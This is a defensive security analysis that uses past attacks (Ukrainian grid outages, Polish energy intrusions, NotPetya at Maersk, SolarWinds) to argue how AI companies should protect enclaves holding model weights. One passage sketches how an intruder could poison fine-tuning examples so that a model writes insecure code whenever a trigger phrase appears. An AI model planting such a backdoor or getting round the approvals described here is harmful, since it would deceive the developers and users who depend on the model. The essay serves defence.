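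The third attack took place on 10 October 2022, during the full-scale war. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) described it in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, written for Mandiant, the security firm that responded to the incident. The intruders had been in the victim's network since June 2022 or earlier, and Mandiant could not determine how they got in.

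The attackers reached the control segment through a hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical server. One of them held the substation control software. The attackers used the hypervisor to insert a virtual CD into that machine, which was set to run CDs automatically. The files on the CD started a utility that came with the control software and passed it a list of commands. Mandiant did not recover the commands but believed they opened circuit breakers. The power cut coincided with missile strikes on several Ukrainian cities, including the victim's.

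How the intruders gained control of the hypervisor is not public, so the case is weaker evidence about remote access than the 2015 blackout. It shows, however, that a boundary around a virtual machine must include whatever runs that machine. A stricter login on the control software would not have stopped someone who could attach a disk to the virtual machine through the hypervisor. The control software was also an outdated version that accepted the intruders' commands by default, a setting its maker had changed in 2014.

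### Polish energy sites in December 2025

Ten years after the first Ukrainian blackout, attackers entered Polish energy companies through VPN accounts that still had no second login factor. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, covers coordinated attacks on 29 December 2025 against at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers.

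Each farm had a single device that served as both VPN entrance and firewall. Its login page was reachable from the internet, and some accounts needed only a password. It is unclear exactly how the attackers first got in, because they reset the devices and destroyed most of the logs, and some devices had previously had flaws that let outsiders run code on them. By the day of the attack, they had administrator rights. Many farms had divided their internal networks into segments, but the same device enforced the separation, so anyone with administrator rights on it could cross between all the segments or rewrite the rules.

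The attackers damaged controllers at the farms, and grid operators lost contact with the sites, but electricity generation continued.

At the large heat and power plant, the attackers logged in to a VPN page that offered shortcuts to jump hosts. Some shortcuts contained a stored username and password, which let the attackers into servers that should have required another login. From there they moved to other machines by Remote Desktop, a Windows tool for controlling another computer. CERT Polska noted that staff used the same route, which helped the intruders avoid suspicion. During an earlier period of suspicious activity at the plant, most of the reconnaissance took place during business hours, though CERT Polska could not firmly tie that activity to the same attackers. Security software stopped the attackers' wiper, but only after it had started on more than 100 machines.

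The intrusion at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, took longer to understand. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, traced it to a wind farm. Both sites were connected to a private mobile-data network that the regional grid operator used to communicate with equipment, and the network's settings allowed any connected device to contact any other. The attackers entered the network through the wind farm's cellular router, found a controller at the plant that still had its default password, and used that controller as a gateway into the control systems.

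The attackers had also tried and failed to log in to the plant's own firewall from the inside, but this mattered little because they already had another route. On 29 December they stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system, although customers kept their heat and electricity. The plant's staff at first blamed a contractor who was doing maintenance there. CERT Polska now advises companies to trust such private networks no more than the internet.

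The attackers' identity is less clear than in the Ukrainian attacks. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers largely matched those of a different Russia-linked group, Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The wiper had some similarities to Sandworm's tools, but too few to establish that Sandworm took part.

### What a second login factor would have changed

A second login factor is something a user must provide in addition to a password, such as a code from a phone or the touch of a physical key. Advice after the 2015 blackout in Ukraine usually included one. Kessler, for example, recommended texted one-time codes for any remote access that companies could not avoid. Such advice can give the impression that a second factor would have prevented the blackout.

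A second authentication factor would have blocked the simplest way of crossing into the protected network, in which an attacker abroad types a stolen password into the VPN. ICS-CERT expected a second factor to significantly hinder attackers but called it "not a complete solution on its own". A certificate file offers little protection as the second factor if it is on the same computer as the password, because an attacker who controls that computer can take both.

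That thief could also wait for an engineer to connect to the control network from an infected office computer and enter a code from their phone. The login is genuine, but malware on the computer can then send its own commands through the open session. A physical key prevents someone from logging in elsewhere with the stolen password, but it does not remove malware from the computer its owner is using.

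The attackers in Ukraine had other possible routes. E-ISAC found that the firewall allowed outbound remote-administration connections from the control network. A second factor on incoming VPN logins would not have covered these. The SANS analysts expected attackers who encountered a second factor to look for connections from trusted outside firms, or for support staff whose computers were connected to the internet and the VPN at the same time. An intruder with enough control over the directory service or the VPN device might also have registered their own second factor or turned the requirement off. The Polish attackers had that level of control over the farms' devices.

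Once an intruder controls a dispatcher's workstation, login checks do little to stop them, because the dispatcher has already signed in and the control software accepts any command from that workstation. Limiting what each workstation can do still helps. E-ISAC suggested giving one workstation control of the eastern breakers and another control of the western ones, so that an intruder on either could cause only part of the damage. It also suggested requiring the operator to confirm each action, but an intruder can click the confirmation box if it appears on the same screen.

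A second authentication factor would therefore probably have forced the attackers to change their plan, and it might have delayed them or spared one of the companies. The evidence does not show that it would have prevented the blackout. The attackers had more than six months and adapted their methods to three different control systems.

Delaying the intruders would have helped more if someone had been monitoring the networks. In one case, the intruders began by creating new accounts and granting them privileges, and ICS-CERT concluded that monitoring would have alerted administrators weeks before the blackout. Only one of the six organisations interviewed followed ICS-CERT's monitoring advice, and it suffered no physical effects. This is encouraging but very weak evidence, since two others also escaped physical effects without following the advice.

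### Using a model and reading its files

For a weight enclave, the equivalent of the dispatcher's VPN connection is a researcher's or administrator's session. A researcher may have good reason to access systems that hold the weights to adjust a training run, and an administrator may have good reason to do so to repair a failed server. An intruder who takes over either session gains the same access.

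Some of these sessions let a person use a model, while others let a person read its files. A user sends the model questions and receives answers, but the weights stay in the memory of machines the user cannot inspect. Anyone who can read the files can also copy the weights.

| Kind of session | What staff do with it | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to a model | Test and use the model | Use its abilities; collect answers to train another model |
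| Submitted jobs | Start training or fine-tuning runs | Change the model's behaviour through training material or settings |
| Interactive commands inside the enclave | Investigate faults and try out code | Read or alter the weights; copy whatever the exits allow |
| Administration | Manage accounts, software and network rules | Grant any of the other kinds of access; disable logs |

The attackers in Ukraine opened the breakers and caused the blackout with a few small commands, without having to take anything out of the control network. An intruder with a researcher's session could harm a model in much the same way. Suppose the researcher is allowed to fine-tune the model by uploading examples, and systems inside the enclave then load the weights, train on the examples and save a new version. The intruder could upload examples that teach the model to write insecure code whenever a request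 contains a particular phrase. The intruder would never see a weight file, and the only data to leave the enclave would be a message that the job had finished.

A limit on outgoing data would not stop this. Defences include checking the training material, testing the new version before anyone relies on it, and keeping a trusted copy of the old one. E-ISAC similarly advised electricity companies to store known good copies of control settings and firmware and to check for unexpected changes. But subtle changes to a model are harder to find than changes to firmware, because every legitimate training run also alters the weights.

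Someone with unrestricted access to a model that is good at finding software flaws can misuse it simply by asking it to find them. The Claude Mythos Preview incident, as far as anyone has reported, involved only use of the model. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues also protects a model's inputs and outputs, partly because an attacker can use stolen outputs to distil the model (train another one to imitate it).

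The system itself also has to enforce the distinction between using a model and reading its weights. If a researcher has permission only to use a model but works at a command line on a server that holds the unencrypted weights, a flaw or a wrong setting may be enough to let the researcher read them. ICS-CERT warned electricity companies about the same weakness and advised them to enforce view-only access with a data diode, a device that physically lets data pass in only one direction, rather than rely on software permissions. An AI company could send a training run's progress charts to researchers through such a device, and nobody viewing the charts could send a command back through it.

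### Sessions into a weight enclave

A dedicated workstation is a computer that staff use only for work inside the enclave, without email, web browsing or ordinary office software. It addresses the first step of the Ukrainian attacks, because an infected attachment opened on an office laptop would no longer put malware on the machine used to connect to the enclave. But the Ukrainian dispatchers also had specialised workstations, and the attackers took them over with the company's own remote-control tools. A workstation for enclave work should therefore accept no incoming connections, and the office IT department's support accounts should not work on it.

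Thiergart and colleagues go much further. Their design puts every computer with access to the protected network in a physically hardened room where nobody may use wireless equipment and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Researchers can work from a distant office that meets these conditions, but not from home. A second computer on each desk is a small burden by comparison. The main inconvenience for researchers would be moving code and notes between the two machines, and the company would have to screen whatever they moved.

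Under two-person approval, a sensitive action goes ahead only if a second authorised person agrees. The draft standard requires this for operations on protected weights and their encryption keys, and one of the two people must hold the highest internal clearance. A company can enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works alone. Stealing one person's session is then not enough to carry out the most dangerous actions.

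Dual approval works only if the second person sees the real request on a machine the intruder does not control and has time to understand it. A colleague who approves 60 training jobs a day will probably stop reading the requests, and one who is asleep will delay urgent repairs. NIST's catalogue, on which the draft builds, warns about using dual approval where people must respond immediately. One sensible arrangement would let any authorised person stop a job or close a connection, but require two people to start a job that changes the weights, export a file or widen someone's access.

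Narrow interfaces restrict sessions the most. A researcher sends one of a fixed set of requests, such as "run this test on this model", and receives a result in a fixed format, instead of typing commands inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding in the enclave. They also require code to be tested and signed, which gives reviewers a chance to see what it does before it runs. An intruder controlling a researcher's computer could still submit code, but could not type commands interactively on machines that hold the weights.

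Even approved operations can be dangerous in combination. A program that reads part of a model and another that writes test results may each be harmless alone, but together they could carry weights out of the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. One solution they consider is bundling operations into larger units that engineers have checked as a whole, though this would make software harder to build.

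Review slows exploratory research the most. A researcher who studies a model's internal calculations may try dozens of small changes in an afternoon, each suggested by the last result. If every change needs a test and a signature, that work could take several weeks. Fine-tuning runs and standard evaluations are delayed less because they follow a repeatable pattern. To reduce the burden, the draft lets researchers write and test code more freely in the wider air-gapped network around the enclave. They can do much of their work there on models that need less protection, but anything that requires direct access to the protected weights must still go through review.

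A connected company that considers a complete ban too expensive could allow interactive sessions as a rare exception. E-ISAC's advice for VPNs would suit these sessions well: each connection should have a stated purpose, open only for a limited time, be cut off automatically, and pass through a place where security staff can watch for unusual behaviour. Working hours alone would be a poor test, since intruders can keep office hours too. A session with no matching repair ticket might be a better signal, as might a researcher suddenly opening models outside their own project.

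The same rules would have to cover AI models that do research. Thiergart and colleagues expect their standard to be used mainly by companies whose models write and run experiments with little human help. Such a model needs accounts and permissions, which anyone who controls its instructions can misuse. The draft standard keeps these experiments outside the enclave. If a company instead let a model submit jobs to the enclave, the model could produce requests far faster than two people could review them. The company would then have to slow the research or approve some requests without human review.

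## Shared identity systems and NotPetya at Maersk

Two segments share an identity system when the same directory service or administrator accounts control logins on both sides of the boundary. Whoever controls those accounts can act on both sides, even if a firewall blocks almost everything else. The attackers in Ukraine needed accounts that worked on the control network, and an attacker who controls a shared directory can create such accounts.

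Companies share a directory across network segments so that each employee has one login, one team manages it, and a single change locks out a departing employee everywhere. But machines that belong to a directory have to contact its domain controllers to check logins and collect settings, so a firewall between the segments has to let this traffic through. Permissions also accumulate over the years, until few people can tell which obscure account could end up controlling everything.

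In June 2017 the shipping company Maersk found out how far destructive malware could travel with a single administrator's account.

### How NotPetya spread

NotPetya made Windows computers unusable by encrypting them, then displayed a fake ransom demand. It entered companies through a malicious update of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian program for filing tax returns. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), it reached at least 65 countries, and three quarters of the reported infections were in Ukraine. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), a Columbia University case study, cites a White House estimate of $10 billion in total damage.

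From there NotPetya spread by itself. Gofman, a security researcher at Microsoft, found that it searched the internal network for other machines and tried to log in to them. It used the account it was running under and, where possible, a login recovered from the infected computer's memory. If a machine accepted the login, the malware copied itself there and repeated the process. In Gofman's tests it used only one recovered login per machine, apparently the last one in memory.

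If the logins failed, the malware tried to exploit a flaw in Windows file sharing. The US National Security Agency had found this flaw and written a tool to exploit it, EternalBlue, which a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. According to Steinberg and colleagues, Microsoft had patched newer versions of Windows before the leak and some older ones afterwards.

The patch closed the flaw but did not stop the malware from using stolen logins, because even a fully patched machine accepts an administrator's valid credentials by design. One infected machine with an administrator's login in memory was therefore enough for the malware to spread to the patched machines around it.

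Maersk's *Interim Report for Q2 2017* (2017) states that patches and antivirus updates "were not an effective protection in this case". Adam Banks, then the company's technology chief, later said that Maersk had patched appropriately against EternalBlue, but Steinberg and colleagues write that some of its servers were still running Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported. Even if some old servers were exposed, the stolen logins better explain the scale of the damage.

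### Seven minutes at Maersk

Maersk ran M.E.Doc on a server in its Odessa office. On 26 June, the day before the attack, a domain administrator logged in to that server, inventoried it and logged out. In Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief*, Banks said the administrator's login was the first the malware stole and that it provided "the keys to the kingdom".

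Banks said that the malware then infected 55,000 client computers and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, leaving almost nothing else to infect. Idaho National Laboratory also says the spread took seven minutes, and that encryption took about an hour. Its clock times are inconsistent, because it puts Maersk's systems down by 6:21 a.m. US Eastern time but says Microsoft recorded the command that launched the malware at around 6:30. Still, no account suggests that staff had time to intervene. They took about two hours to disconnect the global network according to Steinberg and colleagues, or six to eight hours according to Banks in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). Eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

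Customers could not book shipments, and 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals had trouble with cranes or gates. Staff turned to paper records and took orders through WhatsApp and Gmail.

It is less clear how far the malware got into operational technology (OT). Idaho National Laboratory counts the cranes and gates as OT that NotPetya affected, and says the malware also reached ships' computers and disrupted tugboats and oil tankers. But Maersk's *cyber attack update* (2017), issued during the incident, listed its tugboat and tanker businesses among those not operationally affected, and the company said it kept full control of its ships. Cranes can also stand idle with no malware in their controls if nobody knows which containers to lift.

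### Where the figures come from

Several figures cited together about the Maersk case come from different sources. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the company's chairman, described the rebuilding at the World Economic Forum in 2018, according to Shepherd's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported the count of domain controllers in Wired, and Bekker quoted his reporting at length in *Inside a Domain Controller Nightmare*. The usual cost estimate comes from Maersk's third-quarter results, as reported in *World's biggest shipping company counts cost of cyberattack* (2017).

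| Subject | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Infected in seven minutes | 55,000 client computers, 7,000 servers | Banks as a serving executive, in Computer Weekly |
| Reinstalled in ten days | 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs, 2,500 applications | Maersk's chairman, quoted by Shepherd |
| Destroyed | 49,000 laptops, about 3,500 of 6,200 servers | Banks, in Computer Weekly |
| Domain controllers | About 150, of which one survived | Greenberg's journalism, quoted by Bekker |
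| Cost, stated in 2017 | $250–300 million | Maersk's quarterly results |
| Cost, stated in 2019 | $350 million | Banks, in Computer Weekly |
| Cost, stated in 2025 | $700 million, excluding lost revenue | Banks as a former executive, in Infosecurity Magazine |

The counts do not quite agree. Banks said 7,000 servers were infected, but he gave the total number of servers as 6,200. He also put the number of applications at 1,200, less than half of Snabe's figure.

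Full recovery took longer than those ten days. Maersk (2017) told investors on 16 August, seven weeks after the attack, that all recoverable applications were running again. That is closer to Steinberg and colleagues' estimate of nearly two months than to the three months Banks gave in 2025.

The cost figures are harder to reconcile. Computer Weekly describes the $350 million as lost revenue, but Idaho National Laboratory includes $30 million of recovery costs in it. Maersk's staff reportedly thought the official $250–300 million was too low, and if the $700 million figure is right, it was far too low. The $700 million comes from one executive speaking eight years later, while Maersk's own figure at least comes from results it published at the time.

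### The last domain controller

Maersk's recovery team found backups of almost all the individual servers, between three and seven days old, but no backups of the domain controllers. The 150 or so controllers copied their data to one another so that each could replace any other, and nobody had planned for losing them all at once. This arrangement works well when one machine breaks, but not when malware can reach every copy with the same account, and it would also spread an intruder's changes to all of them.

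One domain controller survived because a power cut had disconnected it from the network. Greenberg placed it in Ghana, and Steinberg and colleagues follow his account. Andy Powell, who became Maersk's security chief a year after the attack, placed it in Lagos, Nigeria, according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*. Banks, who led the recovery, also placed it in Lagos. The two versions may describe parts of one journey, since Steinberg and colleagues write that a Ghanaian employee carried the data to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew to Britain. Two of Maersk's former identity managers also spoke of rescuing the company's only surviving copy of the data in an episode of the podcast The Ransomware Files.

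Powell said recovering the directory alone took nine days. He thought companies should aim for 24 hours, because they can repair little else until it works. Banks estimated the surviving copy had saved up to four weeks. Even the intact backups were awkward to use, because the index that listed them was on an infected server.

### The redesign that Maersk had planned

Maersk's IT executives had warned before the attack about old operating systems, poor patching and "insufficient network segmentation". Staff had planned a security redesign of the global network, and the company had budgeted for it. According to Steinberg and colleagues, who rely on Greenberg's reporting here, it never went ahead because it did not count towards the performance targets that determined the IT executives' pay. Powell, who was not at Maersk at the time, said that the company had regarded ships, ports and containers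 as critical and its computer networks as less so.

Steinberg and colleagues conclude that segmentation would have contained much of the damage, which is plausible for NotPetya even if the segments had shared accounts. The malware followed a fixed routine, so a firewall that stopped computers in Odessa from contacting those in Copenhagen would have blocked many of its attempts to spread. But a human intruder with the same login would have looked for machines that the firewall let through. The details of the redesign are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have divided the accounts as well as the network.

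Banks focused instead on permanent administrator rights. He guessed that if staff had received these rights only on request and for a limited time, the attack would have hit 400 to 500 machines rather than 55,000. His reasoning fits what happened, because rights granted for the inventory on 26 June could have expired before the malware began to spread on 27 June.

Maersk reported that six of its nine businesses, including all those in energy, kept operating normally. Separate networks, separate directories or the early shutdowns may have protected them. Knowing which would be useful, but Maersk said only that it had contained the malware.

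### Destruction and theft

NotPetya was indiscriminately destructive, and nobody appears to have chosen Maersk as a target. The malware struck companies that had installed the tax software, then spread to other systems connected to their networks. It even hit Rosneft and Gazprom, two Russian state-owned companies. Steinberg and colleagues believe the attackers wanted to punish firms for doing business in Ukraine, but even then Maersk would be one of many victims. Banks could not know this in the first hours, and he wondered whether the attackers were environmental activists, a Chinese competitor, or somebody trying to disrupt the US military, Maersk's largest customer.

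Maersk stated that no data had gone to third parties, and nothing public contradicts this, so the case does not show that a thief could have carried data away. Even Maersk struggled with the one large transfer in this case. The office with the surviving domain controller had such a slow connection that staff had to take the data out by plane.

The Maersk case is good evidence that malware can spread widely through a shared identity system. The credentials for one account, left in the memory of a server in Odessa, were enough to carry NotPetya to offices and ports around the world. The case is weaker evidence about firewalls, because Maersk seems to have had few internal barriers. A shared directory can defeat a strict firewall because of how directories work, and Maersk mainly shows how large the consequences can be. A patient thief with the same account could probably have read many of the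 files that NotPetya destroyed.

NotPetya would not have infected the servers that usually train AI models, because they run Linux. Maersk's Linux machines, mainframes and storage network escaped infection, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But Linux servers can check logins against a Windows directory. If they do, an intruder who controls the directory can log in to the servers, and destroying the directory may lock staff out.

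### A strict firewall with a shared directory

Suppose an AI company keeps its weights on 300 servers behind a firewall that allows three kinds of connection. Researchers send jobs through a submission server. Administrators use a maintenance server that requires a physical key. The 300 servers also contact the company's domain controllers, which are on the office network, to check logins and collect settings. No laptop can connect to the 300 servers directly, so a tester who tried would probably report that the firewall works.

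An intruder in the office network steals a domain administrator's login and takes over a domain controller. They then change the settings that the directory distributes to the enclave's machines, so that each machine runs one additional program. This doesn't require access to the maintenance server or its physical key. At the next routine check, the machines download and apply the new settings, and only the usual traffic crosses the firewall. The program can delete every checkpoint it finds, but copying the weights out would still require a way past the limits on outgoing data.

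Now suppose the enclave has its own directory, with domain controllers inside the boundary, and neither directory accepts the other's accounts. The company can then close the opening for login checks. Control of the office directory no longer gets the intruder into the enclave, because the enclave's machines don't check logins against it. To get in, the intruder has to steal an enclave login together with its physical key, take over somebody's open session, or hide something in a submitted job. Any of these may still do great harm, especially if the victim is one of the enclave's administrators.

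The separation mainly requires extra labour. If 60 people work with the enclave, each needs a second account and another key. Somebody has to maintain a second set of domain controllers, including at night. When a researcher leaves, closing the office account no longer closes the enclave account, so the company has to add a step to its leaving procedure. Enclave accounts should also expire unless a manager renews them, in case somebody forgets that step.

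A second directory helps little if the same administrators run both from the same laptops, because an intruder on one laptop can collect both logins. A small company that cannot afford two teams can still give its administrators a separate account and a separate machine for each directory.

People will keep proposing changes that undo the separation, such as a link between the directories or a single sign-on service that authenticates staff on both sides. Either would bring back the shared identity system, and an intruder who controls a sign-on service may be able to forge login tokens, as the SolarWinds attackers did.

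### Accounts in the draft SL5 standard

The air gap in the design by Thiergart and colleagues rules out a directory shared with the ordinary office network, because machines inside the gap could not contact it. Within the air gap, the draft makes each weight enclave a separate physical and logical domain and lists access controls among the means of separation, but its access and authentication controls do not specify a separate directory or separate administrators for the enclave. An enclave could therefore share accounts with the surrounding research network, where code gets less review. The draft relies on existing high-security standards for many ordinary controls, so this detail may belong in a later version, but it should be specified explicitly.

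The draft's only authentication control concerns AI chips. Each chip in an enclave must prove its identity with cryptographic keys anchored in its hardware, and chips that work together must identify one another without relying on their host servers. This would make it very hard for an intruder who controlled the directory to pass off their own machine as part of the cluster.

The draft allows only approved and signed software to run in the enclave. In the example above, that rule could have blocked the additional program despite the shared directory, as long as the directory's administrators could not change the list of approved software or use the signing keys.

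Two-person approval has a similar weakness. If a shared directory is used to identify authorised approvers, an intruder who can create approver accounts can create two and give both approvals. Splitting a key between the approvers avoids this problem as long as nobody can issue new key parts through the directory.

### Backup, monitoring and virtual machines

Directories are not the only systems that may have power on both sides of a boundary. At Maersk, NotPetya also damaged vCenter, the software that managed the company's virtual machines. Several other kinds of management system can undo the benefit of a separate directory:

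- Backup software has to read the files it copies. If one backup server covers both the office and the enclave, whoever controls it may be able to read the weights and delete the spare copies.
- Monitoring software often has administrator rights on the machines it watches, which is why the account name associated with BMC's product attracted suspicion after the Target breach.
- Virtual-machine management works from beneath the machines it runs. Sandworm used this position in 2022 to get commands into a Ukrainian substation's control software.

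For each system, the company should work out what someone who controlled it from the office could do to a machine in the enclave. If they could do more than read logs, the enclave needs its own installation of that system, with its own accounts. Security staff outside can still receive copies of the logs, as long as they cannot send commands back by the same route.

Thiergart and colleagues require two network encryptors from different suppliers on each link between sites, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not defeat both. They apply this rule only to encryptors, but it would also suit backups. Maersk could restore its data partly because its storage network did not run the software that NotPetya attacked.

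### Offline copies

Computer Weekly and Dark Reading report that Banks and Powell both concluded that a company has to assume an attack of this kind will destroy any backup it can reach over the network. An offline backup is kept on a disconnected disk or tape. Banks described disconnecting backups in a weekly rotation, but in 2019 he considered the problem unsolved for cloud backups because they were difficult to reconnect.

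A weight enclave needs offline copies of its checkpoints. With weekly copies, a wiper could destroy up to a week of training progress. Daily copies would reduce the loss to a day, but staff would handle a portable copy of the model seven times as often, creating more opportunities for theft. The copies should therefore be encrypted and guarded as well as the enclave itself. Thiergart and colleagues already provide for encrypted physical media when a transfer exceeds the enclave's outbound limit, and the same procedures could cover backups.

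The encryption keys also have to survive, so they need to be stored in a different place from the disks. The draft SL5 standard keeps the chips' keys in hardware that the host server cannot read. This is a good defence against theft, but if an attacker destroyed the hardware holding the only key to a checkpoint, the backup would be unusable. Splitting a spare key between two people in different places would guard against both theft and destruction, but it would slow recovery.

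The copy of the directory needs the most care. It contains password data for every account, and a thief could try to crack the passwords at leisure, as Verizon's consultants did at Target. A recent copy may also contain the intruder's accounts. The attackers in Ukraine had access for more than six months, so restoring last week's directory would have let them back in. The company should also keep older copies and check the list of administrators before restoring any copy. An enclave with 60 users has an advantage over Maersk because staff could rebuild its directory by hand from a printed list if necessary.

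The index of backups and the recovery instructions should also be offline. Staff should practise recovery on spare machines, starting with no working directory service and no network, and time how long it takes until the first administrator can log in. Powell's 24 hours would be a reasonable limit.

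## Trusted software and the SolarWinds compromise

Trusted software is code that a protected segment accepts because of where it comes from. It might be an update from a firewall's maker, a driver from a chip manufacturer, or a program written by the organisation's own developers. The boundary lets such code in by design, because machines that are never updated keep every flaw discovered in them. An attacker who alters the code before it leaves its maker can therefore cross the boundary without a login.

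In 2020, attackers hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network management product made by the Texas company SolarWinds, and used it to spy on a small share of the customers who received it. The US government attributes the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. It was far more selective than NotPetya, which also reached its first victims through a malicious update, in that case to tax software, but then destroyed whatever it could reach. The SolarWinds attackers first had to reach the server that built Orion, and later had to get from customers' Orion servers to the data they wanted.

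Software makers protect their updates with digital signatures. The maker calculates a short fingerprint of the finished file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. The customer's computer uses a matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. If anyone changes the file on its way to the customer, the check fails. The check can't detect changes made before signing, which is when the SolarWinds attackers altered the company's updates.

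### From clean source code to a signed backdoor

SolarWinds' programmers kept Orion's source code in a repository that recorded changes. A build server compiled the code into the program that customers installed. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, published in May 2021, the attackers changed the code on the build server only during compilation and never modified the repository.

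The malware that did this is known as SUNSPOT. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security firm that helped with the investigation, describes its routine:

1. SUNSPOT started whenever the build server did, and checked every second whether Microsoft's build program was running.
2. When it found the build program, it looked up which project was compiling and continued only if the project was Orion.
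3. It compared one source file with the version the attackers expected, and left the file alone if the two differed.
4. It saved a copy of the original and put a version containing the backdoor in its place before the compiler read it.
5. When the compilation ended, it restored the original.

The comparison in the third step was meant to prevent build errors, which would have led developers to investigate. The attackers also turned off compiler warnings around the lines they had added, so that no warnings about those lines would appear in the build logs. They could signal SUNSPOT to stop after finishing its current work. CrowdStrike concluded that the attackers had understood Orion's build process before they wrote the malware.

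SolarWinds then signed the result with its genuine certificate, so a customer checking the signature would have found it valid. A colleague reviewing the repository would also have found nothing wrong.

The attackers ran tests before they distributed the backdoor. Cybersecurity Dive dates their first known test to 12 September 2019, and KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reported that an Orion update carried their test code to customers that October. The copy of SUNSPOT that CrowdStrike examined probably dates from 20 February 2020. Versions of Orion containing the backdoor, called SUNBURST, came out between March and June, and the attackers removed it from SolarWinds' systems in June. FireEye, whose software had raised alerts at Target, did not disclose the attack publicly until December.

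### The unknown first entry and the SEC's lawsuit

By May 2021, SolarWinds had evidence that the attackers were inside at least nine months before the October 2019 test, which means January 2019 or earlier. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, also puts the breach as early as January 2019, citing SolarWinds' chief executive. Many accounts date the start of the intrusion to 4 September 2019, which is the date SolarWinds gave in January 2021.

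The attackers spent those months using stolen credentials to study the company. They read some employees' email and moved files that SolarWinds believes contained source code for Orion and other products. SolarWinds could not determine what was in another file, but it may have held data from the customer portal, whose databases recorded customers' names and details that identified their Orion servers. This data would have helped the attackers pick out customers of interest.

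Nobody has publicly established how the attackers got into SolarWinds' network. The company thought the most likely routes were a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, guessing passwords, or tricking an employee. It ruled out a known flaw that it had failed to patch.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, gave a more specific account when it sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. According to a summary by the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024), the SEC alleged that the attackers exploited known weaknesses to enter through the corporate VPN, gained access to the "entire network", and stayed undetected for nearly two years. If this is right, SolarWinds had no effective boundary around the build server.

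The case ended before a trial could test these allegations. In July 2025 the parties told the court they had reached a settlement in principle, but on 20 November 2025 they asked for a dismissal with prejudice, which bars the SEC from bringing the same claims again. The SEC's notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), attributes the decision to "the exercise of its discretion". McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the filing does not explain what changed after July. The dismissal neither confirms nor refutes the claim about the VPN.

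### From the Orion server to the rest of a customer's network

Orion manages servers and network equipment, so it needs accounts on many machines and firewall rules that allow its connections. According to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), administrators commonly gave Orion "pervasive privileges". A customer could segment its network carefully and still have an Orion server with access to most of the segments.

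Once installed, SUNBURST checked for signs that it was running in a researcher's test environment and stopped if it found any. Otherwise it contacted an internet domain the attackers controlled, at irregular intervals and in traffic that resembled Orion's own. It looked up a different address for each victim, so the attackers could choose which victims to answer. They sent those victims to a new address, from which they could control the Orion server directly. On networks they wanted to explore further, they installed a second program, Teardrop.

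The attackers then targeted the systems that manage identities. When an employee logs in, the company's identity server checks the password and any second factor. It then issues a token, a short signed statement of who the employee is and when they logged in. Cloud services such as email check the signature instead of asking for the password again. This is safe as long as only the identity server can sign tokens.

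At some victims, the attackers gained enough control over Active Directory to obtain the signing key. They could then forge a token for any employee that the cloud services would accept. CISA called these tokens "unauthorized but valid". A second login factor did not help, because the cloud services relied on the identity server to check it and the attackers no longer needed that server. Changing an employee's password would not have stopped them either. The most promising evidence for defenders was a mismatch between records, such as a token used at the email service with no corresponding login at the identity server.

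The attackers used the forged tokens to open mailboxes and files stored outside the victim's own network. They read the email of key personnel, including staff responding to the intrusion, so CISA advised victims to discuss their findings through separate channels.

Forged tokens are another reason for a weight enclave not to share a sign-on service with the office. Storing the enclave's own signing key in a hardware module can prevent an intruder from copying it, but an intruder who controls the identity server may still be able to use the module to sign a false token.

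### Customers who received the update and customers the attackers pursued

SolarWinds's download records indicate that 18,000 customers might have installed an affected version of its software, and press reports often describe them all as victims. CISA's *Joint Statement* (2021), issued with the FBI and others on 5 January, distinguished these customers from "a much smaller number" whose systems the attackers had gone on to exploit. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber issues, gave firmer counts six weeks later in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021).

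| Number | What it counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 18,000 customers | Downloads of an affected Orion version | SolarWinds |
| Fewer than 10 federal agencies | Agencies exploited further, as known on 5 January 2021 | CISA |
| 9 federal agencies and about 100 companies | Known compromises on 17 February 2021 | White House |
| Fewer than 100 customers | Customers hacked through SUNBURST, as estimated in May 2021 | SolarWinds |

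The two later totals, from the White House and SolarWinds, differ slightly, perhaps because the White House total includes victims hacked by other means, while the company's estimate covers only customers hacked through Orion. CISA investigated victims that did not have Orion, or that had it but showed no sign of its exploitation, and found that the attackers had sometimes guessed passwords or used poorly protected administrator credentials. SolarWinds based its estimate on a sample of the records that computers create when they look up internet addresses. The company had an obvious interest in a low number, though the government's count is similar.

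On either count, the attackers pursued less than 1 percent of the customers who downloaded the update. That small share should not reassure an AI company, because the attackers chose their victims for their intelligence value. Neuberger said many of the companies were technology firms whose products could be used to launch further intrusions. A leading AI developer would probably have been high on a similar list of targets. She also warned that the attackers had likely compromised any files or emails on the networks they entered.

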